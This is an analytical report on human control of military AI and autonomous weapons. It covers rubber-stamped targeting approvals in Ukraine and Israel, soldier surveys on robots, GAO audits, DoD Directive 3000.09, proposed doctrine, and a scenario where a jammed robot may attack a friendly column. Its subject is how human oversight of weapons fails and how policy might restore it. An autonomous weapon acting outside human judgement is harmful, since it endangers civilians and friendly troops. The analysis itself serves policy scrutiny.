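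The Cipher Brief's article argues that human control is already eroding in Ukraine, even though the formal safeguard remains. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still check the results and decide what to attack. The article asks at what point exhausted analysts start approving the results without checking them.

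The number alone isn't enough to tell. With one analyst on duty around the clock, each item would get about 50 seconds. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could spend 20 minutes on each. Many of the 12,000 may also be repeat sightings of the same vehicle, or targets that nobody has the ammunition to attack. The article calls the loss of oversight a "systemic reality", but to support that claim it would need the number of reviewers, the time they take and the share of items they reject, and it gives none of these.

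Operators have much more control in some cases than in others. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds without seeing the evidence has only nominal control. An FPV pilot who finds a tank and marks it has made a real choice, even though software flies the last kilometre. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, as the article describes it, is designed to attack incoming drones without approval for each one, so people control it through rules about where and when to switch it on.

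Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and prefers to rely on testing, training and doctrine. Her example is the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch more safely, though they remain responsible for the aircraft. The comparison works for an interceptor defending a power station against drones, but less well for a list of suspects, because carrier launches are much alike while each name on the list raises a new question of fact.

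### Secrecy, survivors and other armies

Much of the detail needed to check these accounts is secret. Watling left out the names of units and the quantities of equipment they needed. Some companies refused to talk to Kostiuk and colleagues, who also warn that tactical lessons can be out of date within weeks. Both sides publish their successes, and videos of hits leave out the drones that crashed into trees on the way.

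The sources are also less independent than they look. Kostiuk and colleagues base their estimate that drones caused more than 70 to 80 percent of casualties by 2025 on an interview with Captain Yabchanka. The same officer later told Janes what his unit wanted from manufacturers.

Researchers can interview only the crews who survived, so the methods those crews recommend may look safer than they were. Watling deliberately studied a small group of units that had done unusually well. That is a sensible way to find promising tactics, but weaker units may have used the same tactics and failed.

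No study in this literature compares guided drones with others flown by similar crews in similar conditions. Guided drones may have gone first to the best crews, or crews may have saved them for clear days and easy targets. Ukraine could test the effect of guidance without withdrawing any drones. It could give several similar units a mixed supply, choose at random which drone goes on each sortie, and record every outcome, including failures on the ground and strikes on the wrong target. The success rates in the table all omit strikes on the wrong target.

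Other armies also have to ask whether they would fight the same way. Watling doubts that NATO forces preparing to retake ground should copy Ukrainian units wearing down an attacker from prepared defences. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers, shells and other weapons. Jajcay would advise NATO members to buy mortars and better-made guided munitions before FPV drones. Molloy wants Australia to adopt Ukrainian methods quickly, but to test them first against its own geography and likely enemies, for instance by giving FPV drones to the opposing side in exercises.

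## What soldiers and auditors report

Few armies can watch their robots at work in a war, so most ask soldiers who have used the machines in training. Soldiers can describe discomfort, distrust and daily nuisances that no sensor would record. They are worse at judging their own accuracy. The Australian trainees, for example, felt confident about wrong decisions to shoot. Auditors check whether the army followed its own rules before giving soldiers a machine, and seldom ask what the machine is like to use.

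### Eighty responses about a robotic mule

The Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (SMET) is an eight-wheeled, radio-controlled vehicle that carries up to 1,000 pounds of a unit's equipment and supplies the unit with power. *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule* (An, 2026) describes how an Army Reserve team studied soldiers' experience with the first version from May to October 2025. The team wanted to know what soldiers found useful, how units used the vehicle, what would make soldiers more willing to accept it, and which improvements would be most valuable in future missions.

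The team contacted every unit that had received an SMET. Units that had used it little filled in a survey, which mostly asked them to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Units that had used it a lot gave interviews, and the researchers added their interview notes to the survey data. They merged the 80 responses into 48 sets, each representing a company.

An writes that 48 sets exceeded "the threshold for statistical significance", but no such threshold exists for a number of responses. If the 48 companies were a random sample and half of them wanted a quieter vehicle, the share among all companies could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. That is precise enough to separate a common complaint from a rare one, but not to rank two popular requests. The companies may also have been atypical, because units with strong opinions are more likely to reply.

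Merging the responses could also hide disagreements. If a company commander likes the SMET because it carries his soldiers' water, but the soldier who has to drive, charge and recover it finds it a nuisance, their average response would look neutral.

A bigger weakness is that the team interviewed units that already used the SMET, but gave those that rarely used it a survey with few open questions, based on the vehicle's official requirements. The units that rarely used it may have had good reasons, like the West Point cadets who left a noisy robot behind. A soldier could rate the payload on such a form but had little room to explain why the vehicle never left the garage. An interview would have suited that kind of explanation better.

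An's article explains the method at length but gives none of the soldiers' answers. The Army plans for the next version to carry twice the load, make less noise and supply more power to drones and radios, according to NextGen Defense. The survey cannot have started this redesign, though the changes sound like soldiers' requests. *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards* (Tricomo, 2024) reports that the Army ordered eight prototypes from each of two companies in September 2024. The survey began in May 2025, so it could at most refine what the companies were already building.

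Consulting soldiers earlier had a clearer effect. The U.S. Army's *Small robotic mule, other unmanned ground systems on the horizon* credits soldiers' comments with increasing the vehicle's capacity and mobility and reducing its noise. Soldiers in an early trial valued its load-carrying most, because they reached their objective less tired. In tests before the first version entered service, the vehicles had to carry 1,000 pounds, cover 60 miles in three days and generate enough electricity to charge batteries.

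The Army now plans to reduce the vehicle's noise again. The first reduction may have been too small, or soldiers may always ask for a quieter vehicle. Engineers could find out which by measuring how far away a listener can hear it and asking infantry officers what distance would be safe. Requests for more payload need a similar check, since soldiers can agree that 2,000 pounds would be better than 1,000 without giving anything up. It would be more useful to ask whether they would accept a wider or slower vehicle in exchange.

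### Cadets and autonomous weapons

In 2020, Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* described a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy about serving beside lethal autonomous weapons. A significant majority were unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. The benefits they found most persuasive were safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and their own side, while they found saving money less persuasive.

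The survey could not support the article's conclusion that front-line troops were more apprehensive about robots than their commanders. The respondents were students who had not yet led a unit, and the sample included no commanders. The students were also judging an imagined weapon. A cadet who refuses on a questionnaire to deploy with it takes none of the career risk that a lieutenant takes by refusing an order.

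The survey also predates the mass use of drones in Ukraine. In more recent evidence, serving personnel discuss particular tasks, and their attitudes vary by task. The Israeli personnel were wary of targeting software, while Captain Yabchanka in Ukraine asked for an autonomous defence against drones. A soldier could consistently hold both views, because the first concerns choosing which people to kill and the second concerns shooting down drones.

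Government Executive presented a remedy from Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major who thought infantry would distrust AI if they neither understood it nor trained with it every day. He proposed giving each Marine a removable AI unit with basic infantry knowledge. The Marine would train it in a video game, then plug it into a real robot for exercises or operations. This would adapt the operator and the machine to each other.

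The article cited the cadets' answers as support for this idea, but their reluctance to serve beside autonomous weapons does not show that training a robot would have changed their minds. Yurkovich's own experiment was inconclusive. His proposal would also make testing harder, because a thousand Marines would produce a thousand differently trained robots, and each might behave differently from the version testers had approved. A Marine who took over a colleague's robot would have to learn from scratch how it behaved.

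### A robot's funeral and a deliberate explosion

Bomb-disposal teams have worked with remote-controlled robots for decades, and their accounts are more concrete than cadets' predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?* describes a funeral at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, for Boomer, a robot that had helped its team find and disarm explosives for years before a roadside bomb destroyed it. The troops awarded it a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart and fired a 21-gun salute. In an online discussion, another soldier wrote that such robots "can develop a personality, and they save so many lives".

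A Marine who served in Iraq gave a very different account. His team's robot would accelerate, stop or turn for no reason, and two or three times a week it ended up in a ditch beside a suspected bomb. The Marines then had to call out bomb-disposal specialists, so they were evidently not specialists. One day they blew the robot up on purpose by driving it over a bomb's pressure plate.

A few anecdotes, some from online discussions, cannot show how common either attitude was, but they suggest a simple explanation for the difference. Boomer had reduced the danger to its team, while the other robot kept creating work near bombs. The Marines who despised that robot were right that it was unreliable.

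According to IEEE Spectrum, the Pentagon has enlisted "trust engineers" to change troops' attitudes to machines. More trust would not have helped those Marines, who needed a robot with working controls. The Marine's complaint is more useful to an engineer than the funeral because it describes the faults, how often they occurred and what they led to.

A team's affection for a robot may become a problem if the robot changes. After relying on the robot for years, the team may assume that new software for recognising bombs is just as dependable, although it has never seen the software work.

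### Slow soldiers or slow institutions

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer until May 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *Leonel Garciga Steps Down as Army CIO*), told MeriTalk that adopting new technology was not enough and that the Army also had to change its processes so that its workforce could use the tools. He said this approach had helped especially with business systems. His experience is therefore a limited guide to weapons, because an office worker who misreads a new screen can usually correct the mistake later.

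RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the Army command responsible for future forces, examined the difficulties the Army might face in pairing soldiers with AI for particular combat tasks. One difficulty is that cohesion takes time. In the best small units, soldiers can recognise one another in the dark by outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually learn what their commander needs. RAND expects the Army will borrow from civilian experience with AI but will have to adapt it substantially.

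Soldiers can learn how a machine behaves, unless software updates and new postings keep interrupting them. Better displays and longer courses would help, as would longer postings and fewer updates during a deployment. Commanders and personnel branches, rather than operators or designers, decide on postings and the timing of updates.

In War on the Rocks, a former Army air-defence officer makes a stronger case against blaming soldiers. He commanded a detachment that helped test the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects different air-defence radars and launchers. He noticed that equipment could work as designed while the crew was still "borrowing confidence" from an engineer or trainer standing nearby. He wants the Army's formal requirements for new equipment to include the time an operator needs to become proficient.

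He is now a vice president at a defence contractor, Leonardo DRS, and tells readers that the company has a commercial interest in how the government writes requirements. Some of his evidence is weak. He argues that people are not the problem because the Army met its recruiting target for fiscal 2025 four months early, with more than 61,000 contracts. This shows that the Army can find recruits, but not that they can operate complicated weapons. His evidence about schools is more relevant. Leaders of the Army's Signal School, which teaches communications, have acknowledged that new equipment arrives faster than they can add it to their central courses. They are dividing the courses into modules that soldiers can take at their home bases.

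### Six systems that arrived before the plans were complete

The best evidence about the Army's preparation comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Army Modernization* (2024), GAO compared Army documents with the Army's own guidance and interviewed officials. By November 2023, the Army had given six new priority systems to their first units. All six systems had at least one required part of their planning incomplete, and most had three or more.

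The planning covers eight areas: doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy. Only equipment concerns the machine itself, so the Army's rules account for the many other changes a new weapon requires. GAO also notes that "fielding" means both supplying the equipment and ensuring that the unit can operate it.

GAO found that the Army had left some work incomplete, including planning for training, assigning personnel and building facilities. The public report omits how often each area was incomplete because the Pentagon considered that information too sensitive, so the training problem might have affected one system or all six. The six systems also included more than robots and AI, since the Army's priorities ranged from air defence to rifles and night-vision goggles.

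This kind of audit can show that the Army skipped steps, but not that crews performed badly because of it. Some gaps, such as a missing building, might only inconvenience a crew, while a missing instructor could leave it unsure how to use the equipment. GAO therefore wrote that units "may not be well positioned" to operate the equipment. To measure the harm, auditors would have to test crews from fully prepared units against crews from units that were not fully prepared.

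The Army has a reasonable defence for issuing equipment early. Some of its faster purchasing routes allow this if it has a "get-well" plan for supplying the rest, and a battalion under attack by drones may prefer a weapon it only partly understands to none. But officials also thought they could fix Patriot's "training problems" later, and mostly never did. A get-well plan needs a deadline and someone with the authority to withdraw the equipment if the Army misses that deadline.

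The audit also found problems with older equipment, which the Army passes on to other units as it issues new systems. Some National Guard units received equipment in poor condition, which caused unexpected costs, extra work and training delays. GAO cites the 138 Bradley fighting vehicles that the Army began sending to the Tennessee National Guard in May 2022 as an example of these transfers. Crews that spend training days on repairs have less time to learn the vehicle, and choosing better recruits or rewriting the course would not solve that problem.

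The Army cannot afford the newest equipment for everyone, so it also expects to have several versions of a system in service at once. A soldier who changes units may then meet unfamiliar controls and make the kind of errors Weitz produced by moving levers. Keeping the most important controls the same in every version would reduce that risk without extra training.

The Army agreed with GAO's recommendations to check equipment before transferring it, complete more of the planning before fielding, and document the changes to its processes. GAO still listed all three as open in its latest updates, dated February 2026. The retired officer in War on the Rocks points out that GAO's 2025 review of weapons designed for frequent upgrades examined their cost, schedule and engineering, but not the retraining that each upgrade would require.

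### Asking users and designing for them

Consulting soldiers works best when they can identify a specific obstacle that an engineer can remove. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes tablet software that made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the companies to change it, and soldiers can now log in once while other security checks run in the background. Training would have helped very little, because typing in gloves would still have been difficult.

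During an experiment with the tablets, some soldiers also kept maps on whiteboards. They were still learning the software and might stop with more practice, but the whiteboards were also a sensible backup because some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system when connections failed. In a survey that recorded only whether soldiers relied on the tablet, this precaution would have looked like reluctance to adapt.

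The Army often collects soldiers' opinions at short events run by the offices that develop the equipment. *Soldiers Train With* (Montanaro, 2025) describes a three-day event in Hohenfels, Germany, where soldiers trained for hours on new devices and gave direct feedback. The article was written by a public affairs writer for the office that supplied the technology, and its headline includes the soldiers' praise. Three days is long enough to find a confusing menu, but too short to find out whether soldiers will still carry the device after a month, when the trainers have gone and the batteries are running low.

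*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes Army research on trust that began with interviews, surveys and observation in a tabletop exercise, then added quantitative measures when soldiers fired live weapons with drones. Controller trials at Mezzacappa's laboratory showed that soldiers' preferences and performance can differ.

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows that an army can consult its soldiers and still end up with equipment they may not want. IVAS was a headset that Microsoft developed from its HoloLens goggles to display maps, thermal images and the positions of friendly troops in a soldier's view. The Army had soldiers test successive prototypes, and Microsoft changed the design in response. But in April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had surveyed the soldiers without defining a minimum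 level of acceptance, and warned that the Army could spend up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use.

The field test that followed confirmed the warning. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that most soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort felt it in less than three hours. Soldiers also hit fewer targets, and more slowly, than with their existing equipment.

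The Army had to consult soldiers because only they could report that the headset made them feel sick. But they could not tell the engineers how to fit the optics, battery and computer into something comfortable. Each additional function requested could also make the headset heavier or its display more crowded. Without a minimum score, the Army could treat every bad result as advice for the next version and was never obliged to stop or remove functions.

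Microsoft produced a slimmer version, and in 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the programme. The Army renamed the successor Soldier Borne Mission Command and that September ordered competing prototypes from Anduril and another company, Rivet. Competition gives the Army an alternative if soldiers reject one design, but soldiers could dislike both. In a fair test, soldiers would wear each headset for a full patrol, then shoot with it and with their existing goggles. The Army would judge the results against limits for sickness, speed and missed targets set beforehand.

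## What policy and doctrine require of designers and operators

The main US policy document on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns duties to the people who build these weapons, those who train their operators and the commanders who use them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

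The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can stop it. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous, while Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous. The directive bans neither kind and does not require a person in the loop.

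Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the loss of the F-18 in 2003, an officer readied his launchers without learning from the display that they would then fire by themselves. A display that allowed this would fail the requirement to make the system's actions clear. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

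The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also review their courses regularly and make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of the automation under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The Patriot courses of 2003 would not meet these requirements because they left out the software's known tendency to mislabel tracks.

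These duties overlap because the display has to be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the directive does not limit how much training that may take. A manufacturer could therefore meet the rule with a confusing screen if operators took a long enough course. As written, the rule allows an armed force to address almost any mismatch between operator and technology by adapting the operator.

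Senior commanders have a separate duty to use each weapon in a way consistent with how it was tested and how its operators were trained. A commander who gave five drones to an operator trained to supervise one would probably breach this duty.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that displays, doctrine, procedures and training have together been shown to allow appropriate judgement. This is the directive's most useful provision on teaming because it requires the machine and the operators' training to be assessed together.

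But the review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and other equipment. Air-defence systems like Patriot, whose failures investigators have documented best, will usually be exempt, although the basic duties on design and training still apply to them. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress must now be told of each waiver within 30 days, along with its reasons and duration.

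The directive does not apply at all to munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, so it probably does not cover a fibre-optic attack drone until software takes over the final approach. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers targeting software.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the White House ordered a revision in June 2026, proposes to close that gap. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent runs inside a drone or commands many of them. CSIS adds that this would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but the proposed wording would leave out software that recommends a name for an officer to approve in 20 seconds, because that software still depends on human intervention.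 Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. Neither change would help much with decision-support systems unless the directive also set standards for human approval.

### Changes ordered in 2026

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

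The deadline was 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule, which suggests that the Pentagon had missed the deadline or had not published the new text.

The memorandum indicates what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, by which it means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It orders a training curriculum to teach staff the limits of current AI. It also requires contracts or other means to stop a company from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That last rule mainly addresses dependence on suppliers, but it could also spare operators some unannounced updates.

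Doctrine has moved further toward autonomy than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the guidance, a person initiates actions in current practice, but in future systems AI could initiate them while a person monitors, and future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of present systems, but in the future systems described, operators would be on the loop. They would have to do the kind of monitoring that Fitts's group warned about in 1951 and that people have done badly since. The guidance says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for unambiguous ethical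 guidelines, but does not supply them.

### Duties that someone can test

A duty is easier to enforce if two inspectors watching the same trial would agree on whether the weapon passed. The table applies that standard to the directive.

| Duty in the directive | Who must meet it | Possible test | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can switch functions off | Designers | Time operators as they try | How many seconds are acceptable |
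| The display shows who does what | Designers | Pause a mission and ask operators what the system will do next | The share who must answer correctly |
| Attacks stay within set times and areas | Designers | Run the weapon up to its limits, with and without a radio link | Little, where the limit is a clock or a map |
| The service certifies its operators | Training commands | Inspect the records | Whether the course worked |
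| Operators understand the limits of the automation | Training commands | Plant wrong labels and count how many operators catch | The pass mark, and how rare the errors should be |
| People exercise appropriate judgement | Everyone | None as worded | What "appropriate" means |

The US government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable for a directive that covers both torpedoes and drones, but it is a weak reason to leave the term undefined in the requirements for a particular drone. Those requirements could state how many seconds an operator needs and how many planted errors she must catch.

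A Senate committee tried to define the phrase more precisely in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

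An inspector could check for most of these features, and the record of near misses would provide the kind of data needed to judge how well crews catch errors, which was missing for the Patriot crews of 2003. But an inspection would not show whether a tired operator can use the features in time. The draft assigns that question to the Pentagon's testing office, in the same year that the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

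Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported. ARI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defences that must react faster.

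The rule's main merit is that anyone with a log file could check compliance. But five seconds is too short to prevent the failures already on record. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, and the Israeli officer who described approving names from Lavender spent 20 seconds on each, so both would have complied. A longer minimum would have more effect, but only if the screen also gave the operator independent evidence to examine. ARI's other proposal would make companies document a system's training data and known failures before they win a contract. This may help operators more, because instructors could build a course around those failures.

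The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some of its AI projects do not follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten told auditors that their requirements did not match the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to represent 300. The staffing shortage is stronger evidence of a problem, since the office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

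### Systems integration rules, Britain and the United Nations

The Pentagon's policy on human systems integration, Instruction 5000.95 of 2022, applies to far more than autonomous weapons. It requires programme managers to consider seven subjects together: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, habitability, safety and occupational health, and protection of the force. The aim is to get the best total performance at the lowest cost over a system's life.

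The policy therefore counts the cost of a display together with the cost of the training it requires. An inspector can check that a manager wrote a plan and consulted specialists, but would find it much harder to check whether the manager struck the right balance, because the policy gives no rule for weighing a better screen against a week of training.

Britain's equivalent for AI is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024. It makes named senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI there. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires that the people involved appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that the design explicitly include ways to help them do so. This rule is better than its American counterpart in one respect, because designers cannot rely on training alone to provide that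 understanding. British policy also rejects weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is no easier to test than the American one, but an auditor can at least find out which officer accepted the risk.

At the United Nations, governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its use. It also agreed that states should give operators appropriate training and instructions. The group then worked on elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts centered on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

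The limits on time, area and target are the most valuable part of the UN text for an operator, because someone can set them before launch and a tester can check whether the machine stays within them. The line on training is much weaker, because a government could satisfy it with a single afternoon lecture.

### Time to proficiency as a requirement

None of these rules limits how long operators may take to learn to use a machine. In War on the Rocks, the former air-defence officer, who now works for the contractor Leonardo DRS, proposes making time to proficiency a formal requirement alongside range, reliability and lethality.

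He would count the days from a typical operator's first use of the system until she can carry out the mission unaided in realistic service conditions. She must also be able to spot trouble, respond sensibly, correct her own mistakes and justify what she did. Passing a written test or finishing a course would not be enough.

This measure expresses the effect of a confusing menu in training days. Suppose that a battalion has 60 operators, replaces 20 of them each year and receives two software updates a year. Operators learn console A in 10 days and need one more day for each update. Console B takes 25 days, plus four for each update. Each year, console A requires 200 operator-days for newcomers and 120 for updates, a total of 320. Console B requires 500 and 480, a total of 980. At present the maker of console B pays for none of the extra 660 days. Nearly half of console B's total comes from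 updates, which would be left out if only the initial courses were compared.

Officials trying to speed up procurement will object that another requirement means more delay. The officer replies that the delay already exists. If a weapon arrives early but sits unused while its unit struggles to learn it, the delay has only moved from the programme's schedule to the unit, where nobody measures it. This argument is convincing for a complicated command system, but less so for a cheap drone that will be obsolete in six months, because a formal test might take longer than the learning.

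Companies could also game the measure by coaching the soldiers who take the test. He proposes that the government choose the soldiers, describe them in the requirements document, and give companies no more access to them than they will have to real crews. Those are sensible rules, but the test also needs enough people. Even if ten soldiers all reach the standard within the limit, about a quarter of all operators could still fail to do so. To show with 95 percent confidence that nine in ten operators would succeed, 29 soldiers would have to take the test and all pass.

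Oversimplification is a harder problem. A machine can be quick to learn because it hides evidence an expert would want, or because it leaves the operator only a button to press. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, was presumably easy to switch on. The stopping rule is a partial safeguard, since an operator who can't see the evidence will struggle to recognise a problem or explain a decision. But the test must include wrong labels and unfamiliar situations, and the weapon must also meet an accuracy standard, because otherwise the quickest way to shorten the course is to remove the operator's judgement from the job.

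The measure also doesn't account for forgetting. Operators who learned the skill in ten days may have lost it after six months with little practice, so it would be worth testing them again later.

The officer's employer could profit from the change if its products do well on ease of use. The definition would still help a buyer, as long as someone without such a stake sets the number and runs the test.

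### Specialists and a new command

*Building the Army's Human Advantage*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues for investing in people. The argument is strongest where the machine changes faster than the job. An operator who can read terrain, suspect a decoy and tell a commander that a plan will fail can still use those skills with the next drone, but time spent learning one model's menus is lost when that model is replaced. Hawley's studies of Patriot crews also support longer postings.

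The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes guidance that the acting US Army secretary, Adam Telle, issued on 1 October 2026. The guidance sets up the Army's Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, orders wider career fields in robotics and uncrewed systems, and places autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery, engineering, supply and training formations.

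*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a separate joint command, which would cover all the services, to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, called for instructions to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December and the nomination of a commander by 7 January. The mission statement it quotes refers to scalable, cost-effective systems and to winning the "cost exchange", but does not mention training or human judgement.

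The joint command may never exist in that form. The president can create one under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but the budget and purchasing powers the defence secretary wants may need new legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own career fields and authority over operational testing. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has doubts.

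A career field would help most with the machines that are hardest to supervise. A soldier who expects to spend ten years with air-defence software has a reason to learn how it fails, and the Army has a reason to pay for the training. A career field would help less with small drones, because armies want every infantry squad to use them and cannot put a specialist in each, so a limit on learning time makes more sense there. With only a career field, the Army would end up relying on experts to compensate for bad displays. With only a limit on learning time, it would have simple displays but nobody who understands what they leave out.

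The specialists and the test authority also need to stay somewhat separate. If one command buys the robots, trains the operators and judges the trials, an officer who reports that the operators cannot cope is criticising their own command's purchase.

### Three models of doctrine

Policy sets minimum duties, and doctrine describes how a commander should use the machine. Three approaches proposed in 2026 differ in who would do most of the adapting.

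"Meaningful human command" treats the machine somewhat like a subordinate. The commander gives it a mission order with limits, and it chooses its actions within them. "Humans as handlers" pairs a trained specialist with a particular system, as armies pair handlers with military dogs. The military ethicist Anthony Pfaff sets out design requirements for the software used in mission command. Mission command is the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and letting them choose the method.

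The table sets out what each approach would need in order to work.

| Approach | Machine | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | Recognises the bounds of its order and stays inside them | Monitors, and reports when the situation no longer fits the order | Writes bounds that a machine can apply |
| Humans as handlers | Behaves consistently, including after updates | Trains with one system long enough to predict it | Listens to the handler about what the system can't do |
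| Pfaff's design requirements | Carries the purpose and limits of the mission as well as the task | Checks that the software has represented the commander's intent correctly | States the purpose precisely enough to encode |

Meaningful human command puts the heaviest new burden on the commander. A lieutenant ordered to "hold the bridge" knows without being told not to shoot refugees crossing it, but a machine will avoid shooting them only if the order includes that restriction and its sensors can tell refugees from soldiers. Officers would need practice in writing such orders, and simulators could provide it by executing each order literally and showing the result.

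The handler model adapts the operator most and has the best precedent, since armies already know how to select and train dog handlers. It also fits the evidence that people learn a machine's habits by working with it. But a force that wants one person to direct a hundred drones cannot also give each drone a handler, although one specialist might handle a group of identical machines. Unlike a dog, a machine can also change its behavior overnight after a software update, so its handler may have to relearn its habits.

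Emphasizing design requirements shifts the work to engineers, whose changes can be applied to a whole fleet at once. This approach depends on turning a purpose into something software can check, which is fairly easy for "Delay the enemy until six o'clock" but hard for "Avoid actions that would turn the village against us." If a program accepts the second kind of order without a warning, the commander may wrongly assume it can interpret the order.

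### A robot that loses its link

At two in the afternoon, an armed ground robot receives an order to guard a crossroads until six and attack armoured vehicles approaching from the east. At three, jamming cuts its radio link. Half an hour later, the commander learns that a friendly column has taken a wrong turn and will arrive from the east.

Under Directive 3000.09, the robot is an autonomous weapon because its operator has given it a type of target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of vehicle is not specific enough. The robot would therefore normally have needed senior review before entering service. That review should have covered this situation, since the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

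The 2023 text has no separate rule for a lost link. A robot that cannot keep to its set time or area must end the attack or ask the operator, and without a link it can only end the attack. But this robot is still at the right crossroads and within its hours, so that provision does not clearly require it to stop. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when communications failed, but the 2023 text dropped that rule. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons still bars them from doing so, but it places no such limit on a robot approved to choose its own targets.

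With meaningful human command, the outcome depends on the order the commander wrote at two o'clock. If permission to fire was set to expire ten minutes after a lost link, the column passes safely. If the only limit was six o'clock, the robot may destroy the column while obeying a valid order. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any ten minutes that events make the order wrong. The risk of this happening before the order expires is 2 percent if it lasts ten minutes and about 30 percent if it runs for the remaining three hours.

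If the expiry is short, an enemy who discovers it can disarm the robot by jamming its communications. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy and also the situation in which mistakes are most dangerous, since nobody can recall the machine, and both points apply at this crossroads.

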